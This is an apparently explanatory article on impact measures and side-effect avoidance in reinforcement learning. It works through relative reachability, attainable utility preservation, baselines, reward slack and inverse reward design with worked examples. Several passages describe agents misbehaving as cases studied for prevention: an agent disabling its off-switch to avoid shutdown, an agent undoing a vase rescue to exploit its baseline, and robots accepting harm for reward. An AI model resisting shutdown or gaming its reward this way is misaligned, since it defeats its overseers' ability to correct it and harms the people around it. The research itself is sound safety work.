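Suppose the parcel robot can be at its dock or at the customer's door, and a glass jar on the shorter path is either whole or broken, which makes four states. While the jar is whole, the robot can reach all four, including the two in which the jar is broken. After breaking the jar, it can reach only those two. With γ = 1, breaking the jar has an impact of 2/4 = 0.5, and taking a detour around it has an impact of 0.

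A simpler measure would depend only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It would give the same maximum penalty for breaking one jar as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has to break one would have no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking more jars, but each further jar adds less. With ten jars, each break halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the first jar has an impact of 0.5 and the other nine together add just under 0.5.

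### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which have nothing to do with the task and can even be random. For each one, Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the highest discounted total the agent could collect after taking action *a* in state *s*. If ∅ means doing nothing, then

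penalty = sum over *i* of |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

scale = sum over *i* of Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

This λ is a fixed weight, unlike the multipliers in constrained training. Suppose the parcel robot has two auxiliary rewards. One is 1 for every step that ends with the jar whole, and the other is 1 for every step that ends with the robot at the door. The short path takes one step, the detour takes two, and the discount factor is 0.9.

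| First action | Jar whole | Robot at door | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Short path, breaking the jar | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| First step of the detour | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The second step of the detour has a penalty of 1, because the robot gets to the door sooner than if it had waited. The scale is 19, so with λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 study, the short path loses 0.39 points and the detour 0.04. The robot's reward is −1 per step, so it still gains by breaking the jar. To prevent this, λ has to be above 1.9.

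The penalty counts increases in ability as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues justify this with the example of an agent whose operators are about to switch it off. If the agent disables the switch, it can collect more of almost every auxiliary reward than if it does nothing, so a measure that counts only decreases gives no penalty for resisting shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising increases can also discourage an agent from making useful changes.

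### Choosing the baseline

Both measures compare the world with a baseline, and a poor choice of baseline can make the agent do harm. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines on small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. In another, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it from the belt. The table shows the agent's behaviour with discounted relative reachability.

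| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | agent takes the dish off the belt | agent saves the vase |
| The state if the agent had never acted | agent leaves the dish alone | agent saves the vase, then puts it back |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | agent leaves the dish alone | agent saves the vase |

With the first baseline, the agent tries to prevent any irreversible change, including a customer eating lunch. With the second, the vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward for saving the vase and then undoes the rescue. The third baseline penalises each action only once, at the same time as the agent receives any reward for it.

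The third baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the baseline already includes the action that caused the damage. The software therefore has to simulate the following steps with and without the action. Doing nothing can also be a bad reference point. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee on the seats counts as having no impact by comparison.

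### What the tests support

Turner and colleagues tested their method on five small grids. The full version avoided the side effect in all five, but it had a perfect model of its environment and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned from experience alone failed in the grid with the off-switch because of a delayed effect. As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough in one of the grids. In the 2020 study, which used much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a single random auxiliary reward let the agent complete its tasks and avoid many side effects.

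For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure that included the side effect. Their results show that a good weight exists, but a designer who doesn't know which side effect to look for can't select it this way. Too large a weight can also stop the agent from doing its task. In the 2019 study, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary total to zero. The net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, so with λ above 1 the agent never finished. Smith and colleagues suggest that such paralysis may be a good time for an agent to ask a person for guidance.

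A designer could instead bound impact, with a multiplier replacing β. This removes the search for a weight but requires a threshold. If the robot's task includes opening a sealed parcel, which is irreversible, the task itself has an impact. A threshold of zero would forbid the task, and a generous one would allow the robot to break a jar. The designer has to know how much impact the task requires, and the measure has no everyday unit to help them judge this.

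Both measures also look at what the agent can do, which may differ from what people can do. A robot parked in front of a fire door loses no options, because it can drive away at any time, but the people behind the door lose a way out. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that effects on others need explicit treatment. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines side effects by how they affect the agency of other agents in the same environment. This definition would cover the fire door, but the designer has to specify who the other agents are and what they might want to do.

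Work since 2025 has extended these ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a penalty that averages only the negative changes, measured against the third baseline. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which is theoretical, places a similar term above the task in a strict order of priorities.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 tasks for measuring the side effects of language models that use software tools. Each task specifies which objects and fields the agent may edit and whether it may notify anyone. Any change outside these permissions counts as collateral damage. A program can check this exactly, but only because someone wrote out the permissions for every task.

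Training agents to respect such limits is still difficult. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that adding examples of wrong tool calls did not improve on training with correct examples alone. When a request could refer to more than one contact, none of the trained models learned to ask which one the user meant.

### Giving up a stated amount of reward

Saisubramanian and colleagues put the bound on task return instead of harm. Their agent first works out the best return it could earn on its task. It then minimises side effects while keeping its return within a stated slack, δ, of that best return.

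Suppose the side effect is crossing the wet floor. The parcel robot's best return is 10, so with slack it must keep

6 + 4*p* ≥ 10 − δ

where *p* is the share of fast trips. The policy with the fewest crossings has *p* = 1 − δ/4. A slack of 1 point leaves 75% of trips on the wet floor, and a slack of 3.2 gives the familiar 20%. The designer knows in advance how much delivery performance the robot may lose, but not how much harm will remain.

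To find the slack needed to avoid a side effect altogether, the software solves the task twice, once normally and once without the harmful actions. The slack is the difference between the two returns, here 10 − 6 = 4. If the task has no solution without those actions, the user has to choose a slack.

For tasks with many steps, the method turns the total slack δ into a limit on each action. An action is allowed if it loses at most (1 − γ)δ compared with the best action in that state, so the discounted total loss is at most δ even if the agent loses this much at every step. But this rule can be very strict. In one test problem, a car splashes water if it drives fast through a puddle, and slowing down loses 1 extra point. With three puddles, avoiding every splash needs a slack of about 3. With γ = 0.95, each action may then lose only 0.15, so the car can never slow down under the rule as written.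 The researchers report large reductions in side effects at this discount factor, so their software probably applied the slack less strictly.

If a looser rule lets the car lose 1 point at every step, and waiting for a step loses 1 point, the car can wait forever. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds that agents with slack can fail to reach their goal.

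The agent doesn't know its side effects at first, so it learns a penalty for them from feedback. For example, it can ask a person to approve individual actions or let a person interrupt and correct it. In the tests, corrections needed the fewest examples but required constant supervision. The method covers only side effects that appear immediately, always follow from the same action and are not dangerous. When side effects are unavoidable, people can also change the environment. If the warehouse staff dry the floor, the robot can take the fast route every time.

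The slack method gives the task priority over avoiding harm. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reverses the order, applying a limit on harm to others first and using the remaining objective only to choose among the acceptable options. The slack method's order is reasonable for a dirty rug or a splash, and the reverse order is reasonable for injuries.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

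Another approach tries to infer what the designer left out. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, instead of as the definition. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the settings they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(*b* × true return in those settings)

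The true return is the actual value of the behaviour that the written reward produces, and *b* reflects how well the designer writes rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will drive over dirt and grass. She forgets about lava, and the training map has none. On that map, a true reward that heavily penalises lava leads to the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the written reward is equally good evidence for both. The robot can therefore treat the true reward for lava as uncertain.

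Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose the parcel robot's designer tested it in an empty building. Under the written reward, a new route through a crowd earns 10 and a familiar route earns 6. If passing through the crowd is equally likely to be worth −8, 0 or +8, the new route's true value is 2, 10 or 18. The average is 10, so a robot that maximises the average takes the new route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, in which the new route is worth only 2, so it takes the familiar route.

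In simulation, robots that used this method drove into lava less often than robots that optimized the written reward literally. The method worked even without a lava detector, because lava produced unusual sensor readings. Results were worse when software first classified each patch of ground as dirt, grass or target, because the software sometimes mistook lava for the target.

The researchers point out that a worst-case planner also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The method requires the true reward to be among the candidates, and they tested it only on rewards that are simple weighted sums. Krakovna and colleagues add that the method assumes the written reward is right for the training environment. If the crowd was already there during testing and the designer overlooked the robot bumping into people, the robot will treat those collisions as acceptable.

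### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the task reward and some demonstrations by a person, and the software looks for constraints that explain why the person didn't get more reward. The method assumes that the reward is correct and that the person did nearly as well as the constraints allowed.

Suppose a warehouse worker drives the parcel robot by remote control and takes the slow route on all 50 trips, although the fast route earns 4 points more. The fast route has a wet floor, a glass door and a loading bay, and the slow route has none of these. The worker may be avoiding any one of them or any combination, which gives seven possible sets of constraints that all predict the same 50 trips.

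Software can choose the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations, but three sets with one constraint each are still tied. If it picks the glass door when the real reason was the wet floor, the robot will drive over wet floors wherever there is no glass door. One demonstration that passes through the loading bay would rule it out as the reason, so varied demonstrations help more than repeated ones.

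The data also can't distinguish a ban on wet crossings from a penalty for them. A worker who considers each wet crossing 5 points worse than a dry one would also take the slow route on every trip in the data. The two explanations predict different routes only on a trip where the fast route gains more than 5 points, and the robot may first encounter such a trip after deployment.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a simpler way of learning from demonstrations. Their agent compares a person's actions with its own plan and assumes its own action is harmful wherever the two differ. This didn't always reduce side effects, even with more demonstrations, because the agent learned nothing about situations the person never entered. The worker's 50 trips, for instance, don't show what to do when a child is standing in the corridor.

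### Failures that remain with weights and bounds alike

If a harm affects neither the reward nor a cost, training will favor even the smallest gain in reward, however much of that harm it causes. Better tuning doesn't help. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) describes software that automatically adjusts the weights of a designer's extra reward terms and evaluates the result by the main reward. If that reward omits the crowded corridor, so does the evaluation. A multiplier has the same limitation.

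Some harms don't appear in the agent's observations. If the robot's sensors return the same reading for an empty corridor and one with a sleeping cat, no reward, bound or impact measure computed from those readings can protect the cat. The surroundings can also change after testing, for example when a company moves 40 desks into an empty corridor.

Designers can still look for side effects that their own bounds introduce. If the warehouse had recorded bumps before and after it added the wet-floor bound, the rise from 0 to 8 per 100 trips would have been obvious. It takes little effort to log many attributes that nobody has bounded and compare them whenever a bound or weight changes. To find harms that no sensor records, someone has to watch the robot work and ask the people in the corridor.
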